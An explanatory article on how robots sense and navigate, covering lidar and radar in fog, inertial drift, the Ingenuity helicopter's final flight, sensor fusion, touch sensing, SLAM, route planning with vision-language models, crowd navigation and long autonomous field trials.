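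Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. For an object at distance R, the share of the signal that survives is exp(−2αR), where α measures how quickly the fog removes light. Visibility usually means the distance at which an object's contrast falls to 5% of its value in clear air, so α is ln 20 divided by the visibility. With 50 m visibility, α is about 0.06 per metre. An object 30 m away returns exp(−2 × 0.06 × 30), or about 3%, of the signal it would return in clear air.

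| Visibility | α per metre | Signal left at 10 m | At 30 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 70% | 34% | 17% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 55% | 17% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 30% | 3% | 0.2% |

*FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) used these three fog densities in a large set of simulated driving scenes. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect light, and in the simulation this false echo replaces the real one wherever it is stronger. In the densest fog, the lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 m. Doubling the laser's power would add less than 6 m of range, because each extra metre of that fog removes 11% of the signal, and it would also strengthen the reflection from nearby droplets.

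Mist and dust matter much less over a metre or so. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, tested a $90 lidar on a small prototype of a remotely driven wheelchair, with objects up to about a metre away. In the forward direction, the share of readings that were valid was 96% of its clear-air level in water mist and 93% in airborne dust, but only 77% with a thin film over the sensor's window. The comparison is rough because the mix of objects and distances differed between conditions.

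None of the 2,025 scans lost the whole forward view, but the team had left walls and furniture in the background. A check for anything within 1.1 m was positive in all 1,878 scans with a test object and in all 147 without one, so a valid reading doesn't show that the lidar detected the test object. The lidar also scanned a single horizontal plane, so it could not have detected a downward staircase or an overhanging shelf.

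Radar measures distance from the delay of a radio echo, and speed from the change in the echo's frequency. A typical car radar has a wavelength of about 4 mm, at least a hundred times the size of a fog droplet, so the waves pass through fog almost unaffected. Lidar uses light with a wavelength of around a thousandth of a millimetre, no larger than the droplets, so the droplets scatter it strongly. Radar also works well in smoke and dust.

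But radar returns far fewer points than lidar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) simulated vehicles that shared their sensor data in clear weather. Replacing lidar with radar, while keeping the cameras, lowered the score for detecting other vehicles from 84 to 76 out of 100. Metal surfaces can also bounce radar signals along indirect paths, which makes the radar detect objects that aren't there.

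### How far ahead, and how fast?

The range at which a robot reliably detects obstacles limits its safe speed. Its stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), must be no longer than that range. If the range is R, the highest safe speed is

v = √(a²t² + 2aR) − at

where t is the reaction time and a the braking deceleration, as before.

A sensor's useful range is often much shorter than the range on its data sheet. A lidar with 16 beams spread evenly over 30 degrees has 2 degrees between neighbouring beams. At 10 m the gap between them is 35 cm, so they can miss a 12 cm kerb. A beam is certain to hit the kerb only within about 3.4 m. To stop within that distance, a robot that reacts in half a second and brakes at 2 m/s² can travel at up to 10 km/h. If the software needs two beams on an obstacle to rule out noise, the range halves and the limit drops to 6.5 km/h, even if the lidar can measure a wall 100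 m away.

Sensing also takes up part of the reaction time. Chandra and colleagues' lidar completed a scan about every 93 milliseconds, so software that waited for three matching scans before braking would use about 280 milliseconds of the half-second reaction time.

By the same formula, fog slows cars much more than walking robots. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² and detects obstacles 120 m away could travel at up to 126 km/h. If its detection range fell to 36 m, as Panwar and colleagues' lidar's did in dense fog, the limit would be 65 km/h. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h needs a range of only about 1.5 m, so fog that thick would hardly affect its speed.

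### Keeping track of its own movement

An inertial sensor contains accelerometers, which measure acceleration, and gyroscopes, which measure rotation. Software adds up the acceleration to get speed, then adds up the speed to get distance. The sensor needs no light, radio signal or view of the surroundings, but small errors in acceleration grow into large errors in position. A constant acceleration error b produces a position error of bt²/2 after time t. An uncorrected error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position estimate off by half a metre after ten seconds, 18 m after a minute and 1.8 km after ten minutes.

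An error of that size is easy to make because an accelerometer's reading combines the effects of gravity and acceleration. The software has to subtract gravity, which requires an estimate of the robot's tilt. If that estimate is off by 0.06 degrees, the gravity left over looks like a sideways acceleration of 0.01 m/s².

Rough ground makes sensor readings less reliable. When Chandra and colleagues drove their prototype over it, individual readings of sideways tilt had a standard deviation of 62 degrees, which made them useless. On another rough run, vibration loosened a wire, and the inertial sensor recorded only 41 of 100 expected samples, with one gap of two seconds, while the lidar and cameras kept working.

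Outdoors, satellite positioning can correct the drift. Each satellite broadcasts its position and the time, and the receiver calculates its distance from how long the signal took to arrive. It needs at least four satellites, because it must solve for three coordinates and the error of its own cheap clock. A timing error of ten billionths of a second changes the calculated distance by 3 m. Under open sky, an ordinary receiver is accurate to a few metres, and one that uses corrections from a nearby fixed station can be accurate to a few centimetres.

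Satellite navigation signals are extremely weak by the time they reach the ground, so a roof, a tunnel or dense wet leaves can block them. Among tall buildings, the receiver may pick up a signal that has bounced off a wall. The longer path makes the satellite seem farther away, and the calculated position can be wrong by tens of metres without warning. People can also jam or imitate the signals.

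### The last flight of Ingenuity

Mars has no satellite positioning, and a radio signal from Earth takes about 3 to 22 minutes to get there, too long for anyone to steer a flight. NASA's helicopter Ingenuity therefore had to track its own movement. As *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) explains, it used dead reckoning from its inertial sensors and corrected the drift with a camera.

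The camera pointed straight down. Software picked out distinctive points on the ground, such as pebbles and the edges of rocks, and found them again in later images. If the helicopter was at height h and a pebble below it moved past at ω radians per second, the helicopter's speed was roughly hω. At a height of 10 m, for example, 0.1 radians per second meant 1 m/s. An altimeter measured the height. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining measurements by weighting them according to their expected errors, produced a single estimate from all these measurements. According to *Profiling Near-Surface Winds on Mars Using Attitude Data from Mars 2020 Ingenuity* (2024), the filter also estimated the steady errors of the accelerometers and gyroscopes and could subtract them.

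The calculation assumed flat ground. If the altimeter measured 10 m to the top of a ripple while the camera tracked points 2 m lower, the true speed would be 1.2 m/s, not the calculated 1 m/s. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024), which proposes a navigation method for a future Mars helicopter, identifies this assumption as a weakness.

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) designed the Mars helicopter Ingenuity for up to five flights over pebbly, level ground. It made 72 in almost three years, and the later ones took it into a region of steep sand ripples. JPL's *Ingenuity's View of Sand Ripples During Flight 70* (2024) describes how that flight, in December 2023, crossed the widest stretch of nearly featureless sand the helicopter had yet flown over. Ingenuity's chief engineer, Travis Brown, later said at a briefing reported by SpaceNews that the navigation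 system was already struggling then. On Flight 71, trouble with the visual tracking triggered an emergency landing. Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 m/s, five times what its designers had allowed for, and bounced, but it seemed undamaged.

On 18 January 2024, controllers sent the Mars helicopter Ingenuity straight up on a short flight to check its systems and find out where it was. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), Ingenuity climbed to 12 m, hovered and took pictures. It began to descend 19 seconds after take-off, and at about 20 seconds its navigation software could no longer find enough points on the ground to track. By 32 seconds it had landed and stopped transmitting. Controllers regained contact the next day, and pictures that arrived six days after the flight showed broken rotor blades.

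The investigators concluded that navigation errors had probably caused Ingenuity to land at high sideways speed on the slope of a ripple. The impact tipped it suddenly, and the fast-spinning blades bent until all four snapped about a third of the way from the tip. The damaged rotor then shook so hard that the rest of one blade tore off, and the surge in power demand cut communications. The similar damage to all four blades suggested that they had broken under similar bending loads, rather than by hitting the ground as the team had first suspected.

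The investigators were surer of some steps than others. Flight data directly recorded the loss of trackable points. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, named visually bland terrain as the root cause and said steep slopes may have contributed. The team inferred the hard landing from photographs of disturbed sand but could not determine exactly when the blades broke. Fatigue or hidden damage from Flight 71 might have made them fail just before touchdown. Grip said several scenarios fit the data and this was the most likely.

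Ordinary inertial drift is unlikely to explain the sideways speed. Over the last 12 seconds, an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would add only 0.12 m/s. False matches between images of bare sand could cause a much larger error. A one-degree error in the estimated tilt could too, adding about 2 m/s.

SpaceNews reports that Ingenuity's electronics, battery and sensors still worked after the crash. The camera had recorded the sand correctly, but the sand had few features to track, and the software was designed for pebbly ground. The investigators recommended navigation that works better over bland ground, so they evidently thought a better system could have navigated with less visual detail.

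### When does a second sensor help?

Ingenuity's navigation is an example of sensor fusion, which means combining several sensors into one estimate. Suppose lidar gives a robot's position with a typical error of 10 cm and radar gives it with a typical error of 30 cm. If the errors are independent, the best combination weights each measurement by one over its error squared. The combined error σ follows from

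1/σ² = 1/10² + 1/30²

and comes to 9.5 cm, so in clear air the radar adds almost nothing. If smoke then raises the lidar's error to 2 m, the best combination relies almost entirely on the radar and has an error of about 30 cm.

This works only if the software detects that the lidar has become less accurate. If it still uses an error estimate of 10 cm, it will give the lidar 90% of the weight, and a 2 m lidar error will shift the combined position by 1.8 m.

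Mukherjee, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, tested a way to notice the change. They took a ground robot through underground tunnels with no satellite signal, along a P-shaped route and through a round tunnel. The robot travelled each route once in clear air and once in dense artificial smoke. It made one estimate of its position from lidar and inertial sensing and another from radar and inertial sensing, and its software selected which to use.

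To choose between lidar and radar, the robot used a neural network that monitored twelve quantities, such as the number, density and brightness of the lidar returns. The team had trained it to reproduce only the patterns from the clear P-shaped run, so it reproduced unfamiliar patterns badly. When the error stayed large, the robot switched to radar. It also switched if the latest lidar scan was more than 1.5 seconds old.

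In clear air the robot kept using lidar. On the smoky P-shaped route through a tunnel, it switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the lidar data stopped. The lidar-based position became so inaccurate that it typically differed by 18 km from the position the robot used. When Mukherjee and colleagues stopped the network from monitoring the number and spread of lidar returns, the robot switched only after 125 seconds.

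The team had no independent record of the robot's position, so the radar's accuracy in smoke is unknown. The position the robot used typically differed from the radar estimate by 1.1 m, but all of that difference arose before the switch, because the two were identical by design afterward. In clear air, radar and lidar typically differed by 6.5 cm.

Adding sensors helps much less when they fail together. If a camera and a lidar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both will miss the same obstacle only 0.01% of the time. But if half of each sensor's misses have a shared cause, such as fog or a splash of mud, both will miss about 0.5% of obstacles, fifty times as many. A third sensor that relies on light would not reduce these shared misses. Radar helps because it fails for different reasons, but it usually shares a battery and a computer with the other sensors. Chandra and colleagues' lidar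 kept running when the inertial sensor dropped out, but both would have stopped if their shared computer had crashed.

The gain from radar can also be smaller than the physics suggests. When Panwar and colleagues added radar to a system with cameras and lidar, the detection score in their densest fog rose only from 0.655 to 0.663, a smaller gain than in lighter fog. Their radar pointed forwards and covered only 43% of the vehicles, and their simulation left out the strength of the echoes. But the simulation also favoured radar by assuming that fog had no effect on it.

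Sensor fusion can introduce errors of its own. If a knock turns the lidar by one degree relative to the camera, the two sensors' estimates of where an object 30 m away is will differ by about half a metre.

### Lost signals and misread ones

Some information never reaches a robot's sensors. For example, cameras, lidar and radar can't measure from a distance whether a slab of rubble will bear the robot's weight, so the robot has to press on the slab to find out. More often, when a robot misses an obstacle, it is hard to tell whether the sensors received no signal from the obstacle or the software misread the signal.

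Panwar and colleagues had the same scenes with and without fog, so they could separate what the camera failed to capture from what the software failed to recognize. Software trained to detect vehicles in clear camera images scored 0.69 out of 1 on clear images and 0.27 in the densest fog. The same kind of software, trained on foggy images, scored 0.65 in that fog. Training on foggy images therefore recovered about nine-tenths of the loss, so most of the loss came from the software misreading the images rather than the camera missing the vehicles. Cleaning up the images before running the clear-weather detector worked less well, scoring 0.44 at best.

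With lidar, however, more training data could not make up for the missing returns from beyond 36 m. The experiment used uniform, simulated fog and only four-wheeled vehicles, so pedestrians in real fog might be harder to detect. Even so, it suggests that a robot's failure in bad weather may not be a fixed physical limit.

In May 2021, years before its last flight, Ingenuity also misread good data. One camera image went missing in mid-flight, and every later image was marked with the wrong time. The software kept correcting for errors that didn't exist, which made the helicopter rock back and forth. It landed safely because engineers, expecting the rotors to kick up dust, had programmed it to stop using the camera just before touchdown, IEEE Spectrum reports.

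### Do robots need a sense of touch?

Roboticists disagree about whether robots lack an essential signal when they use their hands. Touch sensors measure where contact occurs, how hard it is, and sometimes the shape of the surface. Some robots estimate force from the current in their motors or from the slight bending of metal in the wrist. Another design, GelSight, uses a block of soft rubber with a reflective coating on one face. According to MIT, three coloured lights and a camera on the other side reveal the shape of whatever presses into the rubber. Touch sensors detect nothing until contact. They also tend to be expensive and delicate, and usually cover only a small part of the hand.

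Rodney Brooks, whose companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that humanoids can't learn human-level dexterity by watching videos of people. He points out that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text after engineers had spent decades learning to record and transmit them without losing what people need to understand them. Nobody has an equivalent way to record, store and replay touch, so the training data leave out the touch information that dexterity depends on.

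A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors for light pressure, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a demonstration Brooks cites from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles and drops matches, and takes about four times as long. Brooks concludes that robots will need better touch sensing than any laboratory has yet built, and that even minimally dexterous humanoids are more than ten years from profitable use. He has a commercial interest in this conclusion because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

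Within months, Physical Intelligence's results on Benjie Holson's everyday tasks challenged the argument. Holson, a colleague of Brooks, had expected robots to need force sensing to use a key and spread peanut butter, but the company's robots did both with cameras alone. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he explains how a camera on the wrist can stand in for touch. The robot's rubber fingers bend when they grip, and the bread squashes under the knife, so force can be estimated from the images. If a rubber finger bends one millimetre for each newton of force, a 2 mm bend corresponds to 2 newtons. GelSight uses the same principle, with the camera inside the finger.

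Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that most of the tasks needed less than nine hours of demonstrations each. The robots failed two of the hardest tasks because of the shape of their hands. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool. The company also made the key task easier by having the robot pick its key up from a table. In Holson's original version, which IEEE Spectrum published, someone drops a key ring into the robot's hand and the robot must sort out the right key without putting the keys down.

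So Brooks was probably wrong that vision can't be enough for tasks like these, though touch may still matter for speed and reliability. The woman with numbed fingertips did eventually light the match, helped by feeling in the rest of her hand. The lack of touch might explain why Physical Intelligence's robots are slow and have a low success rate, although there are other possible causes.

A camera also can't replace touch where it has no view, such as when a hand searches a pocket for keys. Even with a clear view, it can be too slow to follow some signals that skin detects. An object that starts to slip can vibrate a hundred times a second, but a camera that takes 30 images a second can't track vibrations faster than 15 a second.

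Holson still considers it an open question whether cameras are enough. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away and now says at least six. He sees reliability and safety as the biggest bottlenecks, because a robot that handles one sock well may fail with a different sock, on another table or under different lighting.

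## How does a robot find its way, and what stops it?

A robot with a full battery and clean sensors still has to work out where it is, choose a route, and put its feet or wheels on ground that will hold them. Robots have improved much faster at keeping their footing than at choosing where to go, and in 2026 many of the things that stop them outdoors are problems with choosing a route.

### Drawing a map and finding a place on it

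A robot can find its position by comparing its sensor readings with a map. But to draw the map, it needs to know where it was when it took each reading. In a place nobody has mapped, it has to draw the map and find its position at the same time, which engineers call simultaneous localization and mapping, or SLAM.

The software first predicts how far the robot has moved since the last lidar scan or camera image, using wheel turns, leg movements and inertial sensors. It then shifts and turns the new scan to match the existing map as closely as possible, which gives a second estimate of the position. It combines the two estimates, giving more weight to the more accurate one, and adds the new scan to the map at the corrected position. It repeats these steps for each new scan.

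The errors that remain still add up, because the software aligns each scan with a map that already contains the earlier errors. Suppose a robot walks a 1 km loop around a park, and its estimated position drifts east by 1 cm for every metre it walks. When the robot returns to the gate where it started, its estimated position is 10 m east of it. If the software recognizes the gate, which engineers call a loop closure, it can measure the whole accumulated error at once.

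The software can then correct the whole path, not just the current position. It treats the path as 100 steps of 10 m and finds the smallest changes to these steps, measured by the sum of their squares, that bring the end of the path back to the gate. Changing a single step by 10 m would give a sum of 100, while changing every step by 10 cm gives 100 × 0.1² = 1, so the software spreads the correction evenly. This moves a bench at the halfway point 5 m west on the map and removes the drift along the whole path.

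Real drift is less regular. If the error in each step is random, with the same typical total of 10 m, recognizing the gate reduces the typical error at the halfway point only from about 7 m to 5 m. Some errors go undetected. If worn wheels make the robot overestimate every distance by 1%, its map of the loop will be 1% too large, but the ends will still meet perfectly. Recognizing many places along the way therefore helps. *DigiForest* (2026), which describes robots surveying European forests, notes that the quality of both the path and the map depends on frequent loop closures.

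A false match can do more harm than a missed one. If the software mistook the second-floor landing for the first-floor one, it would merge the two floors on its map, and the robot might deliver its parcel to the wrong flat.

### Corridors, tunnels and pipes

Matching a lidar scan to a map works only if the scan changes when the robot moves. In a plain corridor, a robot that moves 10 cm to the left gets 10 cm closer to one wall and 10 cm farther from the other, so lidar tracks its sideways position well. If it moves a metre forward, the walls look the same. The scan then fits the map equally well anywhere along the corridor, and the software can badly misjudge how far the robot has gone.

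Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM*, sent a small wheeled robot through underground pipes 40 to 80 cm wide. Ordinary lidar matching produced a map that showed the pipe as much shorter than it was. Wheel sensors can help because they measure forward movement without needing landmarks. *DARE-SLAM* (2021) compared wheel sensor readings with lidar in an office corridor to detect when the lidar was losing track. But wheels slip, and the sensors' errors also grow with distance.

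Kim and colleagues instead used the joints between sections of pipe as landmarks. The joints look nearly identical, so the software records the small bumps and dents around each one on the way in. On the way out, it compares each joint with the stored ones and accepts a match only if enough points on the surface line up. A match shows where the robot is along the pipe, and the software uses it to correct the earlier path too, as in the park. The method reduced drift in the pipes and in tunnels hundreds of metres long. However, the robot has to pass the same joint twice, so the method can't correct drift on a one-way trip.

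Pedestrians in a crowd can hide the landmarks a robot needs to find its way. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) proposes steering the robot and pointing its camera partly to keep landmarks in view.

Many working robots avoid the hardest part of SLAM by using a map that people made earlier. They then only have to find their position on it, and errors in that position don't distort the map.

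### The route and the next few metres

Robots usually plan at two scales. A route planner uses a map or satellite image to choose the general way to the destination, and a local planner uses the latest sensor measurements to choose the next few metres. The local planner can avoid a bin that someone left on the path this morning, which the map doesn't show, but it needs the route planner to avoid a path that ends at a river 300 m ahead.

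*Bridging vision-language reasoning and learned control for legged navigation in the wild* (Miki, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-legged robot called ANYmal that uses both scales. A person clicks a few points on a satellite image, and a route planner joins them along known hiking paths, with a waypoint every 2 to 5 m. A local planner updates the robot's steering towards the next waypoints ten times a second. Its map covers the 8 by 8 m around the robot in 40,000 squares, each 4 cm wide, and gives each square a height and several scores for how suitable it is to walk on.

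A map of such scores is called a traversability map. The simplest kind uses only the shape of the ground. For example, *PIVOT* (Jiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) fits a small plane to the lidar points in each square and calculates a score from its slope, roughness and height relative to its surroundings. The planner looks for the path with the lowest total score. If gravel scores 1 per metre and grass scores 3, crossing 6 m of grass adds up to 18 and going round by 12 m of gravel adds up to 12, so the robot goes round. If a van blocks the gravel, the robot can still cross the grass, whereas a planner that classed grass as impassable would find no route.

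How heavily a route planner should penalize a stretch of ground depends on the robot, and even on its software. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes two walking programs trained for the same 22 kg robot, which has a wheel at the end of each leg. One could handle a 24 cm step. The other, designed for flat ground, could go down a staircase with 13 cm steps but not up it.

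Planning only a few metres ahead can lead a robot into a dead end. When Miki and colleagues gave their robot a goal beside a railway and let it use only the shape of the ground, it crossed the rails and got trapped on the other side. To try to prevent this, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues made traversability maps from satellite images and aerial lidar (*Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, 2026). They trained the software on 1,130 km of GPS tracks that people had recorded while driving, mostly away from mapped roads. The tracks show where somebody got through, but undriven ground may also be passable, so the training treats it as unknown.

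On seven off-road routes with a large wheeled robot, the long-range planner cut interventions by about 85% compared with local planning alone. Its paths were within 5.5% of the length of a human driver's, while the local planner's were within 13.9%. However, the tracks came from unknown vehicles, so some of the ground may have been passable for a jeep but not for the robot.

### How robots learned to handle rough ground

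In June 2015, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots. According to WGBH's *At DARPA Challenge Robots Slowly Move Toward Better Disaster Recovery* (2015), 23 robots each had an hour to score eight points for tasks such as driving a car, opening a door and climbing stairs. Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015) reports that three teams scored all eight, and that the winner, South Korea's KAIST, took 44 minutes. Many other robots did badly despite help from human controllers. MIT Technology Review's *Why Robots and Humans Struggled with DARPA's Challenge* describes robots that grasped empty air, walked into walls or toppled over.

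Walking robots of that period mostly took steps that software had calculated from a model of the robot and the ground. If the ground was a few centimetres higher than in the model, or softer, the calculation was wrong and the robot could fall.

Most legged robots now learn to walk by trial and error in simulation. Matsuzawa and colleagues' robot, a typical example, walks using a neural network that receives the angles and speeds of the joints, the body's rotation, the direction of gravity, the network's own previous command and the desired speed. For rough ground, the network also receives the previous set of readings, which brings its input to 114 numbers. Its 16 outputs are target angles for the twelve leg joints and target speeds for the four wheels.

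At first the simulated robots fall over. Each gets a score for moving at the commanded speed, with deductions for faults such as high torque, jerky movements and a tilted body. Training adjusts the network to raise this score. Robots that cross their patch of ground move on to steeper slopes and higher stairs, and robots that fail go back to easier ground.

A program trained this way could easily fail on a real robot, because no simulation matches one exactly. So the engineers add random errors to the simulated sensor readings and random delays to the motor commands, and the network has to learn movements that work anyway. During training, a second network rates how well the robot is doing, and it can use data available only in the simulator, such as the friction of the ground. The walking network never gets this data, so it doesn't depend on it when it controls the real robot.

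The walking network also gets no camera or lidar data. If a foot hits a step, the joint stops short of its target angle, and the network has learned to respond by lifting the leg. In simulation, at least 90% of the robots got up stairs with steps as high as 23 cm. With rigid legs and only the wheels turning, none got up any stairs. The real robot later climbed steps of about 20 cm on a forest staircase covered in leaves.

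Learning can also compensate for weaknesses in the hardware. On a long test drive with the manufacturer's own controller, the robot stopped after 1.4 km because a hip motor had reached 86 °C. Its legs had slowly spread apart as it rolled, which increased the load on the hips. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained a gait that lifts the feet from time to time to bring the legs back into position. In a comparison at about 28 °C, the robot overheated after 34 minutes with the manufacturer's controller, while with the new gait its hottest motor levelled off at around 60 °C.

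Rough ground became much easier for robots to cross because engineers no longer had to describe every contact between foot and ground in advance. The robots in *DigiForest* walk through real forests. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that leapt onto a 60 cm step and briefly reached 4.25 m/s on an indoor obstacle course.

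### Why does route choice lag behind?

DARPA's Subterranean Challenge, whose final took place in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021, showed both the progress and the remaining limits of walking robots. Teams had an hour to find 40 objects in an unknown course of tunnels, caves and urban underground spaces. Only one person per team could supervise the robots, over a poor radio link. According to *ArtPlanner* (2023), every team that DARPA funded brought at least one legged robot.

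*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that the winners and runners-up each found 23 objects, and that the winners came first because they reported their last one earlier. Their four ANYmals walked between 240 and 687 m each. In a practice run, one robot caught its foot in a railway track and shut down when its motors drew too much current. Another stopped at the top of a long staircase because its lidar couldn't detect the bottom, so it couldn't plan a path down. The supervisor had to order it down directly.

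Miki and colleagues argue that deciding where to go is now the bottleneck, because an inexperienced person with a remote control can guide the same robot through difficult terrain. The robot's body and reflexes are the same with or without the person, so the difference must lie in how the route is chosen. This seems right for trails and streets, but it is less convincing for ground that a human operator can't get the robot across either, such as deep mud.

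Reflexes are easier to learn than route choice, partly because their results come quickly. A bad step leads to a fall within a second or so, and a simulator can easily produce millions of falls. A bad choice of route may cause trouble only ten minutes later, so the robot learns much less from each attempt. Walking can also be learned in a simulator that models only heights, forces and joint angles, while route choice would require realistic puddles, fences, warning signs and farmers' fields, and some account of what they mean.

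Vision-language models, which take in images and text and reply in text, offer a way around this because they have learned about puddles and fences from the internet. Miki and colleagues built a system called ROAM, in which an OpenAI model receives camera images every ten seconds and lists what is in view, with a risk between 0 and 1 for each item. A faster program then marks those items in each new image, and the planner calculates the risk at each point by weighting each item's risk by the probability that the item is there. If gravel has a risk of 0.1 and grass 0.5, a point that is 70% likely to be gravel and 30% likely to be grass gets a risk of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.22.

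The robot could then respond to things it couldn't detect from geometry alone. It left a gravel path when a sign warned of road works, crossed the grass, and came back when a second sign marked the end of the works. It also walked around a mannequin lying on the path. When the team tested an older planner that used only the shape of the ground, the robot stepped on the mannequin's leg.

The model was much worse at drawing a path itself. In 27 photographed scenes, the team asked it for a route as a list of points in the image. Only about 70% of the path lay on safe ground, and the path reached the goal in at most five scenes. For a straight line to the goal, 90% lay on safe ground. When the model only named the risks and ordinary planning software drew the path, 99% was safe and all 27 paths reached the goal. The model was an early version of GPT-4 with vision, so current models may do much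 better. But *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) cites a similar drawing test in which models scored 34 and people scored 75.

### The freezing robot

Crowds pose a different difficulty, the freezing robot problem, which Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once a crowd is complicated enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes unnecessary detours.

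Suppose two people walk towards a robot in a corridor 3 m wide, one of them 1 m from the left wall and the other 2 m from it. Each is half a metre wide, and the robot's software allows for each drifting sideways by up to 0.3 m per second. Three seconds from now, each person could be anywhere in a band 2.3 m wide. Together the two bands cover the whole corridor, so the robot stops.

Trautman and Krause showed that better predictions are not enough. If three people walk abreast down the same corridor, the gaps between them average less than 40 cm. A robot half a metre wide that predicted their straight paths perfectly would still find no way through. A person in the robot's place would keep walking, because the others would move over. The planner fails because it does not account for how people react to the robot.

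The obvious remedy is to include people's reactions to the robot in its predictions. Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this in 488 runs through a university cafeteria (*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, 2013). At about one person per square metre, their robot did about as well as one steered remotely by a person. A planner that did not model cooperation between people and the robot behaved unsafely more than three times as often, and a simpler one that only reacted to nearby obstacles failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

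Other researchers have tried to keep the robot from getting stuck. *Frozone* (2020) predicts where pedestrians are likely to trap the robot and steers it around that area. *L2B* (2020) lets the robot address people in its way to clear a path, as a person would by saying "excuse me".

More recently, robots have been trained to move through crowds by trial and error, as they have been trained to walk. Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, trained a simulated robot among 11 to 16 pedestrians in a space of 3 by 3 m, then tested it with up to 21. It reached its goal in over 99% of runs, but only 86% of runs were successful and free of collisions. Older rule-based planners were often safer but froze much more. Bumping into someone on about one trip in seven would be unacceptable on a real pavement. The simulated pedestrians also followed fixed rules, and real people may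 cooperate either more or less than they did.

Freezing is usually a better failure than a collision, since a stationary robot rarely hurts anyone. Designers can make a robot freeze less often by accepting more risk, so a robot that never freezes isn't necessarily better at navigating.

### Long trips in 2025 and 2026

In December 2025, Matsuzawa and colleagues took their robot to the Tsukuba Challenge, an annual test of robots on public paths in a Japanese city. The 2.8 km course included pavements, a park and three staircases, with ordinary pedestrians around. The robot finished all six runs, each in a little over an hour. A person had to help in two runs, once to remove a misplaced traffic cone and once to stop the robot when it moved into the oncoming lane to pass a parked truck.

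This is an impressive record, but the team had already made a detailed map of the area by riding around it on a bicycle with a lidar. An operator also walked with the robot and confirmed at every road crossing that it was safe to continue.

Miki and colleagues had no such map for their walks in the Swiss Alps. On a 10.1 km trail near Zermatt, with a descent of 1,220 m, ANYmal walked on its own 96.7% of the time. Both major interventions happened at construction sites. In one, the language model had correctly listed a fence, but the program that marks items in the image failed to find it, and the robot walked into it. On a 2.38 km trail around a lake, the robot was autonomous 97.5% of the time, but people had to stop it at the water's edge and help it past a turnstile. The team walked each trail only once, in daylight and mostly good visibility, and the robot needed a mobile internet connection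 to reach the language model.

Jiao and colleagues had a large wheeled robot repeat a 1,277 m route five times over three days. People had already taught it the route, which passed through tall grass, through woods, across a car park and around a building. The robot normally planned from the shape of the ground, and it sent lidar images to GPT-5 only when this gave no path. GPT-5 then estimated how much power, shaking and wheel slip to expect. These estimates matched later measurements fairly well, with R² between 0.57 and 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit.

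The robot covered 59.6% of the distance by itself using geometry alone, and 97.0% with GPT-5's help. In tall grass, which lidar records as a solid object, its share rose from 12.3% to 100%. But the full route took 65 minutes with GPT-5 instead of 45, an average of only 1.2 km/h. The paper reports that interventions fell from 11 to 3. These must be counts per trip, not totals for all five trips, because the paper also gives 413 m between interventions, which is 97% of the 1,277 m route divided by three.

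Shorter trials have tested robots in darkness and in forest. *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* (2026) reports that its robot completed all 20 of its trips in a mine, partly in complete darkness, although the trips averaged only 36 m. *DigiForest*'s ANYmal robot made four trips in a Swiss forest plot that the team had chosen for its light undergrowth.

| Study | Ground | Distance | Distance per intervention |
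|---|---|---|---|
| Matsuzawa and colleagues | Pavements, park, stairs | 6 × 2.8 km | 8.4 km |
| Miki and colleagues | Alpine trail | 10.1 km | About 5 km (major ones only) |
| Jiao and colleagues | Grass, woods, car park | 5 × 1.28 km | 413 m |
| *DigiForest* | Forest, light undergrowth | 4 × 152 m | 102.5 m |
| *Efficient Autonomous Navigation of a Quadruped Robot in Underground Mines* | Mine | 717 m in 20 trips | No interventions |

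A robot can drive itself for a high percentage of a route and still stop early if nobody is there to help. If interventions came at random, once every L kilometres on average, a robot would complete d kilometres without help with probability e^(−d/L). For a 1 km trip, that gives 89% at Matsuzawa and colleagues' intervention rate and 9% at Jiao and colleagues' rate. Real obstacles aren't random, though. A closed gate stops a robot every time, and a robot on a route without gates may need no help.

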